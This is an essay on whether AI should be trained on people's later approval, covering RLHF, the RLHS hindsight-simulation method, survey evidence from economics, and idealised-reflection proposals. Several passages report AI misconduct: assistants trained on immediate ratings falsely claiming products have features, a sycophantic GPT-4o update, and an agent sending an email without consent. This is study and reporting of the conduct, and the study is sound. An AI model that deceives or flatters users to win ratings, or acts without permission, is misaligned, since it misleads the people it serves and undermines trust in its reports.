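# Aligning AI with what people would later endorse, judged against contingent valuation evidence

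## What is hindsight endorsement, and why test it against survey evidence?

Hindsight endorsement is the approval a person gives to an action or outcome afterward, knowing how it turned out. Some researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) want to build systems that aim for this later approval instead of what people ask for or enjoy in the moment. Their proposals rest on the assumption that a later verdict is better evidence of what someone really wanted than an earlier one. Economists and psychologists have been collecting evidence on a closely related assumption since the 1960s, mostly by asking people in surveys to value things they have never bought or experienced, such as a cleaner river or a wilderness they will never visit.

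### Alignment and human feedback

Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to act in line with human values. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) splits it into a technical question, how to make a system reliably follow some set of values, and a normative one, what those values should be. He considers six things a system might follow: a person's instructions, the intentions behind them, the preferences their behaviour reveals, the preferences they would have if they were rational and informed, their interests, and moral values. A person's actual later verdict, which isn't on the list, falls somewhere between the preferences their behaviour reveals and those they would have if they knew more.

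The standard way to put human approval into a chatbot is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that human raters prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Engineers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. Then they collect human preferences, usually by showing a person two answers to the same prompt and asking which is better. They use these preferences to train a second model, the reward model, which scores answers by how much people would like them. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score well. RLHF is now only one part of the training that comes after a model first learns from text. Other parts reward answers that a computer can check, as in mathematics, but RLHF is still the main way human taste shapes the model.

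The rater in this process normally judges an answer right after reading it, which is convenient but can produce misleading ratings. Suppose a shopper who wants an 8K television asks a shop's chatbot about three models, and the chatbot lists two of them as 8K. The shopper buys one of the two and rates the advice five out of five when the chat ends. A week later the television arrives and isn't 8K. When asked to rate the same advice again, the shopper gives it one out of five.

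The example is adapted from *RLHS* (2025), in which Liang, Hu and colleagues trained a chatbot on end-of-chat ratings and found that it made this sort of false claim about resolution. The rating of five is an immediate rating, given before the shopper knew the consequences, and the rating of one is a hindsight rating. They point out that an immediate rating depends on the shopper's forecast of how the purchase will go, and that the chatbot supplies much of the information behind it. Training on immediate ratings therefore rewards a system for raising expectations, whether or not the television lives up to them.

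### Three versions of the target

The simplest form of hindsight endorsement is a later rating that somebody actually collects. A shop, for example, can wait until an order is delivered and ask the customer again. This is slow, and someone has to work out when to ask. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension called BITE to collect such ratings. It asks users to rate a chat soon after it happens, then watches for an email on the same subject, such as a booking confirmation, and asks them to rate the chat again. Over two weeks it captured 182 chats from eight people, who rated 71 of them a second time, on average 44 hours later. Trust ratings changed in 40 cases and fell in 32 of those.

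This evidence is weak because trust was the only one of five measures where the change reached statistical significance (p = .045), and five independent tests at the usual threshold would produce at least one false positive more than a fifth of the time. Ratings of clarity and accuracy also mostly fell, which makes the trust result a little more believable. Most of the chats were about homework, though, and under a tenth were about shopping. The email was also only a hint that something relevant had happened, so some of the "later" ratings may have come before any real consequence.

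A simulated later rating avoids the wait and doesn't require anyone to live with a bad television. After the shopper chooses, a language model describes what would probably happen next, and an evaluator, who may be a person or another language model, rates the advice in light of that outcome. Liang and colleagues train on ratings of this kind. The evaluator judges a description of the outcome without having lived through it.

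Idealised endorsement is the rating a person would give under better conditions than real ones, such as full information or long reflection. For the shopper, this might mean having read every specification sheet and thought calmly about what the television was for. Idealised endorsement is close to Gabriel's informed preferences, with which he raises two difficulties. First, a designer has to correct the preferences people actually show, so the result no longer comes purely from observation. Second, a fully informed person who reasons well can still want things that harm themselves or others. Coherent extrapolated volition, the best-known AI proposal of this type, would apply the idea to humanity as a whole.

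Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, give a more formal definition of what they call reflective endorsement. Let τ stand for everything that happens over a stretch of interaction between a person and an AI, and let θ_T stand for the person's preferences at the end of it. They write

D_refl(τ; θ_T)

for the person's dissatisfaction with τ, judged from θ_T. It is high when the person, looking back, would prefer some readily available change to what happened. An AI's policy is acceptable only if this number stays below a chosen tolerance, ε_refl. So a shopper who likes the television might still score as dissatisfied, if a better one at the same price was sitting next to it in the shop.

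Whoever applies the definition has to choose T, and the verdict on delivery day could be quite different from the verdict five years later, when the screen fails. The person also makes the judgment as they are at the end, however they came to be that way.

### Why a later verdict can differ from an earlier one

The shopper's rating fell from five to one because they found out that they hadn't got the 8K they had wanted all along. The case for hindsight is strong here, because the later rating applies the same preference to better information. One of the BITE participants had a similar experience. She had confidently emailed colleagues about a workplace policy, relying on ChatGPT's description of it, and a colleague then told her that the policy had been repealed. Her first rating was a mistake, not the result of different tastes or priorities, and following it would have served her badly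 by her own standards.

Hindsight ratings are harder to interpret when the person's values have changed. Suppose the shopper keeps using the chatbot after the television arrives, and for months it plays down the importance of resolution. Eventually the shopper stops caring about 8K and rates the original advice a five. On Kanwal and Tran's measure, dissatisfaction is now low. But the chatbot got that rating by changing what the shopper cares about. This is a case of preference influence, which is a change in what a person wants caused by the system that is supposed to serve those wants.

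Something like this can happen even if the chatbot isn't manipulative. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that preferences shift with age, hunger, scarcity and other factors, and that people often come to value an option more simply because they chose it, especially when their initial preference was weak. The shopper might come to like the television more because it is now theirs. Many changes in preference are also welcome, as when someone learns to enjoy a kind of film they used to find dull. Kanwal and Tran think AI influence on preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself, and their framework combines reflective endorsement with limits on manipulation. That seems right, and it means that later approval isn't enough on its own, even in a framework based partly on it.

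Or the answer may be noisy. The shopper might give a three on Tuesday and a four on Thursday without having learned anything or changed their mind. Wording matters too. The same person might give different numbers on the same day if asked "How helpful was the chat?" rather than "Did you get the television you wanted?" Kanwal and Tran cite a classic experiment in which people favoured a medical treatment more when they read about survival rates than when they read about the equivalent death rates. They also cite work showing that people express different preferences depending on whether they choose between options, rate them or price them. Psychologists call such preferences "constructed" because people form them while answering.

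Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, measured how often people change their answers to the same question. They asked participants which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Each session had 60 such pairs, and six of the pairs came back twice in every session, with the layout shuffled so that participants wouldn't recognise them. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, over a period of up to two weeks, the average participant changed their answer to a repeated pair around 6 to 20 percent of the time. The rate was higher for pairs with harder trade-offs. Participants never learned what happened to a patient, so new facts about the outcome can't explain the changes.

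Changed values might explain some of the inconsistent answers. The participants who answered the repeated pairs most consistently also tended to base their choices on fewer features of the patients as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues offer two explanations, and a record of choices doesn't show which is right. These participants may have been getting tired, in which case an AI should arguably follow their earlier, more careful answers, or practice may have helped them settle on what they thought, in which case the later answers are better.

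A pair of ratings doesn't show why the two differ, which is a problem for hindsight endorsement. One BITE participant said that the repeated surveys had made them more aware of how readily chatbots affirm what users say, and more critical as a result. A lower second rating from that person could be a response to facts or the result of a new standard that the study itself had produced. Gebreegziabher and colleagues had no comparison group that rated the chats again without an intervening event, which would have helped to distinguish the two. Collecting more ratings averages out purely random noise, but it doesn't remove a wording effect that pushes everyone in the same direction.

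### How economists measure what people want

A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from choices with real consequences. If the shopper pays $900 for one television and passes over another at the same price, an economist infers that they preferred the first. Gabriel notes that an AI can observe such choices, but he doubts that they deserve much authority. Ignorance and addiction lead people to choose things that hurt them, and people who have had few opportunities may learn to want less. Behaviour is also a poor guide to what people prefer in situations they rarely face. The television purchase is a simple case of ignorance, since it reveals a preference for a set that the shopper *believed* was 8K.

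A stated preference is one that a researcher infers from what people say in a survey. The great advantage of stated preferences is that they can cover things no shop sells. In *Contingent Valuation*, Carson (2012) gives the example of someone who wants to protect a wilderness area they will never visit. Economists call this passive use value, and it generally leaves no trace in market behaviour. The obvious worry is that people can say they value something without giving anything up for it. A chatbot rating is also a stated preference, in a loose sense, because the rater usually gives nothing up by clicking on five instead of three.

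Willingness to pay is the most a person would give up to obtain a stated change. If the shopper would pay at most $150 extra for 8K, their willingness to pay for it is $150. Willingness to accept is the least a person would take as compensation for going without the change. The two figures are often surprisingly far apart. Carson cites a meta-analysis that found similar gaps in surveys and in real transactions, which suggests that at least some of the oddities in survey answers aren't just products of the survey.

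In a contingent valuation survey, people say what they would pay for a described change, usually in a good with no market price. The valuation is contingent on the scenario in the survey, such as a plan to prevent oil spills that would add a certain amount to each household's taxes. Carson, one of the method's main defenders, counts thousands of these studies in more than 130 countries.

### Why the comparison is fair, and where it breaks down

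Contingent valuation researchers have studied for decades how far to trust a person's judgment of an outcome they know mainly from a description, a problem that hindsight endorsement shares. They have compared what people say they would pay with what they do pay, asked the same people again later, and varied the amount of the good to see whether the stated values change. Some of the toughest scrutiny came from parties hostile to the method, which has been used in disputes over oil-spill damages. Exxon, for example, paid for research into its weaknesses. Studies of later ratings for AI are few and recent by comparison.

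Some of the survey findings also apply to choices that AI developers have to make. Carson acknowledges that different ways of asking produce different values, and that marketing researchers and experimental economists find the same thing. Critics conclude that people don't have well-defined preferences about such goods. Carson replies that different question formats give people different incentives and information, so a rational person should answer them differently. We can reasonably infer from either view that a developer choosing between a thumbs-up button, a five-point scale and a side-by-side comparison shouldn't assume that all three would record the same approval.

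The biggest difference between the two cases is that survey respondents mostly answer before the outcome, while hindsight raters answer after it. If respondents go wrong because they can't picture an outcome, we learn little from that about a shopper who has the television in their living room. The problem is probably more relevant to simulated ratings, since an evaluator who reads about a disappointing delivery is in much the same position as a respondent who reads about an oil spill. It may matter most for idealised endorsement, because nobody can ever collect the real rating and check.

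The units differ too. A question about money reminds people, at least in principle, that they could spend it on something else. A five-point rating involves no such trade-off, and it can't go above five, so a shopper who gives top marks for good advice about a television can't give a higher rating to advice that saves their life. A finding about how dollar values respond to the size of a benefit therefore may not hold for ratings. Contingent valuation also deals largely with public goods that everyone would pay for together, whereas the shopper is buying something for their own home.

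No study seems to have connected these two literatures. Alignment researchers do borrow from behavioural economics, as Kanwal and Tran do with framing effects, but that does not test whether the results of contingent valuation hold for ratings of AI. Applying those results to AI is therefore an inference, and it is safer for a simulated rating of an unfamiliar outcome than for the shopper's judgement of a television they can see.

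## What happens when an AI is trained on later ratings?

Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), the method behind the television example, is probably the most direct attempt so far to train an assistant on later ratings. Liang and colleagues simulate both the outcome and the customer who makes the purchase.

### How RLHS works

The main training takes place in an imaginary shop. Each scenario offers three products of one kind, such as televisions, each with a price and eight features. The assistant can see all of these details, but the customer can see at most the prices and has to ask about the rest. Liang and colleagues trained two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, as assistants and used a larger one, Llama-3.1-70B, for every other role.

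A round begins when a simulated customer with one absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution, asks the assistant for advice. The customer thinks over the conversation and either picks a product or leaves without buying. A world model then predicts the outcome, which in the shop is mostly whether the product has the required feature. A judge compares two such visits and chooses the one with the more satisfactory service. Training makes the assistant more likely to give advice like that in the chosen visit. In the RLHF version used for comparison, the judge chooses right after the conversations, before learning how either purchase turned out.

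Liang and colleagues vary how much the judge learns afterwards. With "oracle" hindsight, the judge gets all the information about the outcome. With "partial" hindsight, which is closer to real life, the judge gets only some of it, and none about the products the customer didn't buy. The results below are for partial hindsight.

### Why a false promise stops paying

Suppose the shopper has just finished the chat. Let s be the state of the world, including whether a given television is 8K. Let z be the shopper's state of mind, and θ their preferences. U(s, z; θ) is the utility the shopper can expect from then on, given how someone in that state of mind will act. An immediate rating reflects what Liang and colleagues call the foresight value:

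V_fore(z; θ) = E[U(s, z; θ)], with s drawn from b(s | z)

Here b is what the shopper believes after the chat. The hindsight value is

V_hind(z; θ) = E[U(s, z; θ)], with s drawn from P_W(s | z_W)

where P_W is the world model's picture of the world and z_W is the information that the world model has.

The two formulas differ only in where s comes from. The assistant can raise the foresight value by telling the shopper that a 4K television is 8K, because the shopper then expects to own a better television. The same lie doesn't change s in the hindsight value, provided the world model doesn't take the chat as input. The lie can still affect which television the shopper buys, through z, but if it leads to a bad purchase, it lowers the hindsight value. This is why Liang and colleagues think that even an inaccurate world model is good enough. If the model wrongly predicts that one brand breaks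 down quickly, the assistant may learn to steer people away from that brand, but it still gains nothing by exaggerating.

In practice the separation is incomplete. The judge considers the conversation as well as the outcome, so a charming manner can still raise the rating. Both formulas also use the same θ, so they don't cover an assistant that changes what the shopper wants. That case needs a model in which preferences can change.

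There is also the matter of how long to wait. Suppose the judge sees only the first N steps of what follows, and each step counts γ times as much as the one before. If r_max and r_min are the best and worst results a single step can have, the part that the judge misses can shift the comparison by at most

γ^(N+1) (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.5 and ten steps, this bound is less than a thousandth of the gap between the best and worst step. With γ = 0.99 it is about 90 times that gap, too large to be a useful guarantee. More steps would shrink it, but many consequences of advice about a career or a marriage come later than anyone is likely to simulate.

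### Results with simulated and real shoppers

Liang and colleagues check the ratings against a "true utility" they define for each visit. It is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the customer buys a product that lacks the required feature. Otherwise, it is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the customer paid, so someone who pays $1,000 when a suitable product was available for $800 scores 0.8.

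When Llama-2-7B was trained on immediate ratings with the standard reward-model method, its average rating reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but true utility fell to −0.71. With hindsight ratings, the average rating was 0.41 and true utility was 0.18. True utility was still positive, at 0.12, when the assistant's own, much weaker world model replaced the large one, which fits the claim that the world model needn't be very good.

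The human study used two versions of Llama-3-8B, one trained on immediate ratings and the other on partial hindsight. Liang and colleagues recruited 200 people online and assigned each person one of ten shopping scenarios and one of the two models. Participants received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and chose questions about features and prices from a short menu. The model's replies had been written in advance. After deciding whether to buy, participants gave an immediate rating. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Buyers also chose whether to keep or return the product, which gives the regret rate.

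| Average result | RLHF assistant | RLHS assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A company that collected only immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer either assistant, but their hindsight ratings differed by more than a point, far too much to be chance. Immediate ratings of the RLHS assistant also correlated with true utility, while those of the RLHF assistant had no significant correlation with it. So honest advice seems to make even the immediate rating more informative, presumably because the shopper's forecast is then decent.

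### What the shoppers could learn

The session took about five minutes, and nobody received a television. For "hindsight", participants read whether the product had a feature that the experimenters had told them to want. That fact also largely determines true utility, so hindsight ratings and true utility unsurprisingly moved together. Participants couldn't discover that 8K makes no difference at home, or that they should have spent the money on a holiday. The study therefore shows that later ratings can correct factual mistakes when someone reveals the facts. Because it keeps participants' values fixed, it can't show whether later ratings are better when values change.

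Even on factual matters, a later rating reflects only what the rater has learned by then. Participants who hadn't bought anything learned nothing new before their second rating, so an assistant that talked someone out of a good purchase would not have been penalized. Liang and colleagues also report a similar training failure. A simulated customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two of the three available models had them, one at $950 and one at $770, but the assistant trained on partial hindsight claimed that only the $950 model did. The customer bought it and found that the racks were adjustable, but didn't learn that the same feature was available for $180 less. Kanwal and Tran's measure of dissatisfaction would in principle catch this, since it accounts for better options that were available, but only if somebody told the customer about the cheaper dishwasher.

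The judge in training was a language model, and the evidence that it judges as people do is thin. Liang and colleagues asked 30 people about each of ten scenarios, and the model agreed with the majority's choice of shop in all ten. A judge that agreed with the majority only three-quarters of the time would still match it in all ten about once in 18 such tests. The participants also seem to have chosen straight after the conversations. If so, the check supports using the model for immediate ratings but doesn't directly test it for later ones.

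The group's follow-up strengthens the case against immediate ratings more than the case for hindsight. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used the same shop to measure how often Llama-3-8B assured customers, without grounds, that a product had a feature. RLHF raised the rate from 21 to 85 percent when the model's information didn't mention the feature, and from 12 to 68 percent when it showed that the feature was missing. They also estimated what the model "believed" from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers, and concluded that training had left its grasp of the truth mostly intact but made it less likely to report it.

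Other recent work often uses "hindsight" in a different sense. In *RELACE* (2026), for example, it means re-scoring an AI agent's actions in light of the final result, with no later rating from a person. There doesn't yet seem to be a trial in which people buy real products, use them and rate the advice weeks later.

### Immediate approval in real products

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. The company began to withdraw it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, some expert testers had said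 the model felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it liked it, and OpenAI released it despite the testers' concerns.

The GPT‑4o update combined several changes, so nobody can say how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. This makes it hard to treat the update as RLHS's television shop on a huge scale, although OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published earlier the same week, encourages that reading. It attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and promises to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction," but OpenAI didn't describe how it would measure that satisfaction. Also, the objection that proved right came beforehand from expert testers, not from users' later ratings.

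*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides broader evidence on what users approve of, drawn from 1.5 million conversations with Claude during one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The researchers looked for conversations that could leave people with false beliefs, lead them to adopt the AI's moral judgments in place of their own, or have them hand over decisions and messages that ought to express their own values. One language model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one graded the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. Its grades fell within one level of a human's more than 95 percent of the time, which is a fairly forgiving standard with only four levels.

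Severe cases were rare. The most common type, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in about one conversation in 1,300. About one in 2,100 showed signs that the user had adopted a false belief, and often that they had acted on it. In about one in 5,600, the user had done something that seemed to go against their own values, such as sending a romantic message that Claude had drafted. These figures probably miss many cases, because people don't usually return to the same conversation to report how things went.

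Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumb up or down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds got more approval than average. Among conversations with signs of actual harm, approval was well below average when people had acted against their values, and many of them expressed regret in phrases like "it wasn't me." When people had adopted false beliefs, approval was still above average. Most of them kept believing, even though some had lost money or damaged relationships.

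Hindsight endorsement has a problem when people don't find out that they were misled. Someone who sends a message the AI drafted and gets blocked learns that it went badly, but someone who becomes convinced that their family is spying on them may never learn otherwise, and could well rate the conversation even higher a month later. In the human study of RLHS, participants learned the truth because the experimenters told them. Outside the study, the false belief that produced the high immediate rating may also produce a high hindsight rating.

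The thumbs data can't show how often this happens. Sharma and colleagues saw each conversation on its own, without a second rating from the same person, and people who leave ratings may be unusual. Companies also don't have to train on raw thumbs ratings. When Sharma and colleagues used one of Anthropic's preference models to pick the best of up to 32 answers to each of 360 invented prompts, the share of disempowering answers hardly changed. So the preference model didn't favor disempowering answers, as users apparently did, but it didn't screen them out either.

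People don't seem to turn against flattery just because time passes. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,364 people either discussed personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI for three weeks, or were in a control group without one. The gap between people's willingness to ask friends and family for advice and their willingness to ask the AI was smaller in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group. The difference was only 0.37 points on a seven-point scale, but it appeared early and lasted the full three weeks. Feeling understood by the AI accounted for much of it.

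People can also regret an action that turned out fine. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, an AI agent that can read files and send emails, for five everyday tasks. In one, the agent emailed a professor without showing the student the message first. On five-point scales, the students gave this task 3.70 for success but 4.65 for wanting the agent to ask before acting. All 20 complained in writing that it had sent the email without asking, including one who admitted telling it to send. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret."

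The evidence for regret comes from written comments, since none of the rating scales measured it. The students wrote them right after each task, so the comments don't show whether they still minded a week later. The email task also had the lowest success score of the five, and some of the unease may have been about the email itself. Still, the complaint about permission was unanimous, and an RLHS judge who learned only that the professor had received a decent email would miss it. A later rating for agents needs to cover what the agent did as well as the outcome.

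### Can a language model stand in for the later judge?

RLHS needs a judge that can predict how a person would feel about an outcome. This is easy when the only question is whether the television is 8K. For harder cases, the closest evidence comes from studies that compare language models' survey answers with real people's. None of these studies tested hindsight ratings, so applying their findings to RLHS is an inference.

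Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, gave 37 models the profiles of real Lithuanian employees, had them fill in questionnaires about work and organisational change, and compared the results with data from 263 people. The models generally got the direction of relationships right, for instance between attitudes to change and engagement at work. But the best model scored 0.81 for overall similarity to the human data, slightly below the 0.82 of a statistical formula that used only other respondents' answers. The real answers of the people the models were imitating scored 0.89. The models also avoided the ends of the scale and produced apparent causal links between attitudes that the human data didn't support.

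A judge that avoids the ends of the scale wouldn't do much harm in RLHS, where it only has to choose the better of two visits. Getting the effect of the advice wrong would do more harm, because training depends on the difference between two pieces of advice. A judge could match people's average satisfaction very well and still reward the worse advice. *When simulations look right but causal effects go wrong* (2026) reports this kind of error in a study across 62 countries, in which models simulated how people's climate attitudes would respond to different interventions.

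Tests with willingness to pay have found errors in both directions. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) reviews a laptop study in which GPT-3.5, an old model, valued storage and memory at 64 to 90 percent of what people would pay. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) inferred models' willingness to pay from their choices as travel assistants and found that it was generally higher than human benchmarks. Changes to the prompt could shift these estimates. A developer therefore can't correct a simulated judge by raising or lowering all its values by a fixed amount.

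*Validity Without Ground Truth* (Alexander and Kling, 2026) reports the test closest to contingent valuation. Alexander and Kling took a published survey in which households in three American river basins voted on plans to improve water quality at a stated yearly tax cost, and gave it to six models. Two older models failed the first test. Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes every time for a household earning $75,000, even when the tax was $3,000 a year for five years, and GPT-4o mini still voted yes 87 percent of the time at that price. The two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, voted against the plans more often as the tax rose, and their answers passed every consistency test that Alexander and Kling could score.

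The values from Sonnet 5 and Terra were still far higher than people's. For a modest improvement in the local watershed, people were willing to pay an average of $316 a year, compared with values of $1,155 for Sonnet 5 and $1,623 for Terra. Across all the plans, Sonnet 5's values averaged about four times the human figures and Terra's about six times. A 10 percent rise in household income raised the models' values by roughly 10 to 22 percent, a much larger effect than surveys of people usually find.

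Alexander and Kling asked the models to advise a household rather than imitate one, so the gap isn't strictly a failure of imitation, and the human figures don't settle what clean water is worth. But the result shows that a model can give orderly, sensible-looking values at several times the human level, and that checking its consistency alone wouldn't reveal this. The same could be true of a hindsight judge. Rating honest advice above false advice and cheap televisions above expensive ones is a useful test, but a judge that passes it may still give far too much weight to one benefit when the advice involves a trade-off between two.

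More information about the person would probably help. *Augmenting Survey Data with Generative AI* (2026) found that models predicted what people would accept to give up various goods significantly better when they had rich personal data beyond demographics such as age and sex, although accuracy varied between goods and between groups of people. Liang and colleagues similarly suggest that the outcomes simulated in RLHS reflect each user's preferences and tolerance for risk. But such data describes the person before the outcome. It may be enough to predict that a shopper who wanted 8K will be annoyed to get 4K, but it may be much less useful for predicting how someone will feel about a new city after living there for five years.

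## What if the judge is an idealised later self?

Even a perfect prediction of how someone will feel after five years in a new city might be a poor guide, because that later person could still be misinformed, exhausted or under somebody's influence. Long before chatbots, philosophers addressed this problem by replacing the person's real later verdict with an idealised one. Several proposals for AI have the same structure, and traces of the idea now appear in the documents in which Anthropic and OpenAI describe how their models should behave.

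### Full-information accounts of a person's good

In 1979 the philosopher Richard Brandt proposed testing desires with what he called cognitive psychotherapy. The person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind, at moments when those facts could affect what they want, and nobody flatters, threatens or preaches at them. Brandt calls a desire rational if it would survive this process. The judge is the same person, changed only by having better information and paying more attention to it.

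In Peter Railton's 1986 version, the informed person acts as an adviser, and what counts is what they would want their ordinary, less informed self to want. The change matters because the two may need different things. Someone who knows every street in a city has no use for a map, but would want their ordinary self to carry one. Railton's own example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk because it reminds him of home. Lonnie is dehydrated, which makes milk hard to digest, so a fully informed Lonnie would want the real one to want clear fluids.

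Neither philosopher was writing about AI, but an AI using either account would have to predict what the informed person would say. For Lonnie, that takes some medical knowledge and the safe assumption that he wants to feel better. Railton also thought that people can learn such things from experience. If Lonnie drank clear fluids, he would feel better and might want them the next time. His real later verdict would then agree with his idealised one. Many of the most persuasive examples of idealisation are like this, and they make idealisation look easier than it is.

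### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, applied a similar idea to an AI far more intelligent than people. He begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B. One of his reasons is that Fred will predictably look back and wish he had chosen B. Another is that Fred would have asked for B if he had known where the diamond was.

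Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) extends this to all of humanity. The AI would work out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and would act where those wishes agree. The last condition goes well beyond the diamond example. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and tells himself that he is protecting others, when really he hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. A less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky doesn't count the killing as part of Fred's volition. Yudkowsky also wants the extrapolation to include people growing up together, because they form their views by dealing with one another.

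The judge, then, is an improved version of everyone. The AI finds the verdict by modelling people's minds in great detail, perhaps from a complete readout of their brains, and predicting how they would develop. Yudkowsky doesn't expect the predictions to be clean. He describes three ways in which they can go wrong:

- Spread is unpredictability, as when Fred might or might not want a banana tomorrow.
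- Muddle is self-contradiction, as when Fred would complain whether or not he got the banana.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the verdict to Fred as he is now.

When spread and muddle are too great, the AI must leave the question pending and call a programmer, or shut down, rather than guess. Yudkowsky also suggested that it should be easier for a very distant future self to forbid things than to demand them, though he was already unsure whether this rule belonged in the AI's starting design.

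He was also undecided about whether anyone should check the result before the AI acts on it. One option is a "Last Judge", who looks at the predicted outcome and answers yes or no. But many Americans in 1800 would have been appalled to see interracial marriage in the America of 2000, and giving people today a veto could block moral progress in the same way. Without a veto, though, people might not find out that the extrapolation had gone wrong until it was too late.

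### Christiano's two proposals

In 2012 Paul Christiano, who went on to help develop RLHF, described how to define such a target mathematically. The general approach is called indirect normativity, because the designer specifies a process for finding values rather than the values themselves. In Christiano's version, researchers first record in detail how one person's brain responds to the world. The record defines a model of that person, roughly the simplest program that would reproduce the record. The model is then hypothetically given a simulated room, an extremely powerful computer and as long as it likes to think, and asked to write down a utility function, a rule that scores every possible future. The AI's goal is to bring about a future with a high score.

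This process would be far too large to run, so the AI treats its result as an unknown quantity and estimates it, much as mathematicians can prove things about numbers too big to write out. The AI might be confident from the start, for instance, that the person in the room wouldn't favour killing everyone. The judge is a single person, and Christiano mostly idealises their time and computing power. But the conditions are so strange that the person might emerge with values nobody outside would recognise.

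Christiano's later proposals require much less. In 2014 he described an "approval-directed" AI, which chooses each action by estimating how highly its user would rate that action after considering it at length. He and others have since used the term "preferences-on-reflection" for judgements of this kind, often about the near future. A user who wants a flight booked only has to judge, after some thought, whether the AI's booking was sensible, rather than work out the best future for the universe. Christiano hopes that people would also want, on reflection, an AI that tells them the truth and lets them correct it.

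An AI could learn these judgements from cases in which people actually think at length, perhaps with help from other AI systems. This makes approval direction the easiest of the proposals to test, at least for decisions small enough for someone to think through. But the rater still may not know how the action turned out, so reflection doesn't replace the hindsight in RLHS. The shopper, for example, couldn't have learned that the television wasn't 8K by thinking harder about the chatbot's advice.

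### Reflection in the rules for Claude and ChatGPT

In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues ask Claude to weigh, among other things, a person's immediate desires, the goals behind those desires, their right to run their own life and their long-term flourishing. If Claude disagrees with how a user wants a bug fixed, it can object, but it should then fix the bug the user's way. The test for acceptable reliance on Claude is a form of idealised endorsement: it must be reliance "that a person would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, and would be content on reflection to keep asking, but someone who has told Claude that they want to become a better programmer might not be.

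The judge here is the user, and Claude has to guess the verdict from the conversation, which is fairly easy with code but harder with personal decisions, partly because people may not know how much they rely on AI for them. Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, collected 140,000 past prompts from 52 people and measured how often these people had treated a chatbot as an authority on subjective personal questions, such as whether a relationship was right for them. Participants were often unaware that they did this, and expressed dissatisfaction after seeing the analysis. So an assistant can't take repeated use as a sign of endorsement. But 52 people who donate their chat histories may not be typical, and the analysis may have changed their standards, as the repeated surveys seem to have done for one BITE participant.

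OpenAI revised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models need to understand human intentions and values so that they can use judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. It lists five values and calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation. OpenAI describes this faithfulness as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them," as quoted in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

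*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length the Spec's guidance on reflection, which rules out two extremes. A model shouldn't aim for immediate approval, because that fails people when they have overlooked something, and it shouldn't privately decide what someone "really" wants, because that replaces their judgement with its own. OpenAI's example is an angry email that the user might regret sending. GPT can point this out and help the user think it over, but it shouldn't treat its forecast of what they will decide as a decision they have made. Mowshowitz sums this up as warning people that they are being foolish and then letting them go ahead.

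Under both documents, a predicted verdict on reflection can give the model a reason to speak up, but the user generally still decides. Yudkowsky recommends much the same for human friends. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friends should accept his decision. Yudkowsky thought that a superintelligent AI called for different precautions. OpenAI seems reluctant to go further even when the stakes are society-wide. *Our approach to the model spec*, which discusses an earlier version of the spec, describes benefiting humanity as OpenAI's own goal and not one for its models to pursue autonomously. If OpenAI trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, it would be ruling on morality at a very broad level.

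The essay *How to specify an alignment target* classifies CEV as "semi-static", meaning that people choose a process once and the AI follows it from then on. Anthropic and OpenAI can rewrite their documents whenever they like, so they can correct a poor account of reflection if someone notices it.

### Can one judge know every life?

The philosophers David Sobel (1994) and Connie Rosati (1995) doubted that the fully informed judge could exist. Their case runs roughly like this:

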